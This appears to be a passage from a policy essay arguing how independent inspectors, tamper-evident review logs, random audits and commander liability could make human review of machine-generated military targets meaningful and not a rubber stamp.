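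These differences matter less for some attacks than for others. A planned strike on a house can often wait, as a fraud case can, which gives the army time to record its reasons. The concept has also spread from business to state coercion. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on tools for meaningful human intervention*, the Dutch draft covered the EU's rules for law enforcement as well as the GDPR. The British Act also uses the phrase "no meaningful human involvement" for police decisions. Police have secrets and urgent cases too, but courts can usually review their decisions.

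The Amsterdam court's approach to evidence is therefore better suited to war than the court itself is. Without a public trial, an inspector with a security clearance could require an army to prove that its reviews were real, ask how often they had changed anything, and treat a token review as no review.

### What could stand in for a court

An inspector would need records that the unit under investigation could not rewrite. The Senate committee's draft would preserve the machine's data and logic, but an inspector also needs to know what the reviewer saw, for how long, and what happened after the reviewer refused. At the end of each day, a unit could send a sealed copy of its records to an office outside its chain of command. If it feared a leak, it could send only a digital fingerprint, which the office could use to check whether anyone had later altered the original.

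Missing records would need to have a consequence, or units would have a reason to lose embarrassing ones. Investigators could follow the Uber ruling and presume that nobody had reviewed a target if the army could not produce the log. An exception for records destroyed in combat would be fair, but it should not cover a unit at a secure headquarters that stops keeping records.

Choosing an investigator means trading access against independence. A military inspector can see everything but belongs to the institution under investigation. A parliamentary committee with security clearances is more independent, although its majority may support the war. The First Additional Protocol provides for an International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, which is more independent still but needs the consent of the states concerned. For routine checks, the parliamentary committee's own investigators are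 probably the most realistic option. They should examine a random sample of approvals, including ones where nothing seems to have gone wrong, because checking only suspected violations would miss most rubber-stamp approvals.

Liability should extend to the people who set the pace of approvals. A reviewer with 20 seconds per target may have had no better choice, but somebody decided how many targets to send and how many reviewers to employ. Those decisions leave orders and staffing records, so an investigator doesn't have to guess what anyone was thinking. Crootof's war torts would make the state pay for unlawful harm. A separate disciplinary duty could require commanders to limit approvals to the number that tests had shown their staff could review properly.

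A commander might avoid the duty by praising the teams that approved the most targets instead of setting a quota. The duty should therefore depend on the actual approval rate, whoever ordered it. Commanders would also need a defence for real emergencies, such as a missile attack, but someone outside the unit would have to decide afterwards whether the emergency was real.
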